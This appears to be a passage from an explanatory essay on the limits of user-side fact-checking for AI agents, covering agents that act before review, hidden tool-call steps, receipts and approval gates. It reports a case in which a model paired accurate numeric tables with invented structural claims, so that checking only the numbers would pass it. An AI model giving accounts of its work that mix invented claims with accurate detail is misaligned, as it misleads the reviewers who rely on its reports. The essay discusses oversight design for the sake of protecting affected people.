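Most chatbot use falls outside these rules, so users can choose whether to check an answer. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it answers a question about a bridge, and someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes has no oversight duties. But an employer who used the same model to rank job applicants could be covered.

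### Actions that happen before anyone reads

An annotator needs an answer to mark and a reader who has not yet acted on it. AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, files and email, often act before giving anyone an answer to check. Suppose a museum asks an agent to update its web page about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The agent finds a page with the wrong date, 1938, adds it to the museum's published timeline and emails the new text to local schools. If an annotator then flagged 1938 in the agent's final report, the museum could correct its page, but the schools would already have the wrong date.

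A final report also leaves out most of what the agent did. In the tests by Sánchez, agents that had to search a full folder of documents averaged 16 to 26 tool calls per question, depending on the model. The user would see only one answer, a confidence score and a list of files. Accuracy fell as questions required more linked steps, from 92–100% across the six models with two steps to 38–71% with five. A tool that checks only the last message can't identify which step went wrong.

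Checking only the easiest details may falsely reassure the reader. Sánchez documents one case from real use in which Anthropic's Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented claims about structure. A tool that verified the numbers would have found them correct. This single incident does not show how common the problem is. Sánchez proposes giving each claim a "receipt", a link to the specific evidence behind it, which someone can inspect before signing off the work.

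Receipts help when a person reviews the work before it takes effect. If nobody reviews an action first, the protection has to be in place when the agent acts. The organisation that runs the agent can limit which files and accounts it may use, require approval before it sends or deletes anything, and have a separate program check each step. An annotator could supply evidence at the approval stage, for example by flagging 1938 before the museum's page goes live. This works only if the agent's developer has built in a pause, and a user who must approve dozens of steps may start approving them without checking.

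User-side checking also can't protect people who never see that AI was involved. The schools that receive the museum's email have no chatbot window for an extension to read, and neither does a job applicant whom an employer rejects because of a faulty AI summary. The employer could have checked the summary, but the applicant, who was harmed by the error, could not.
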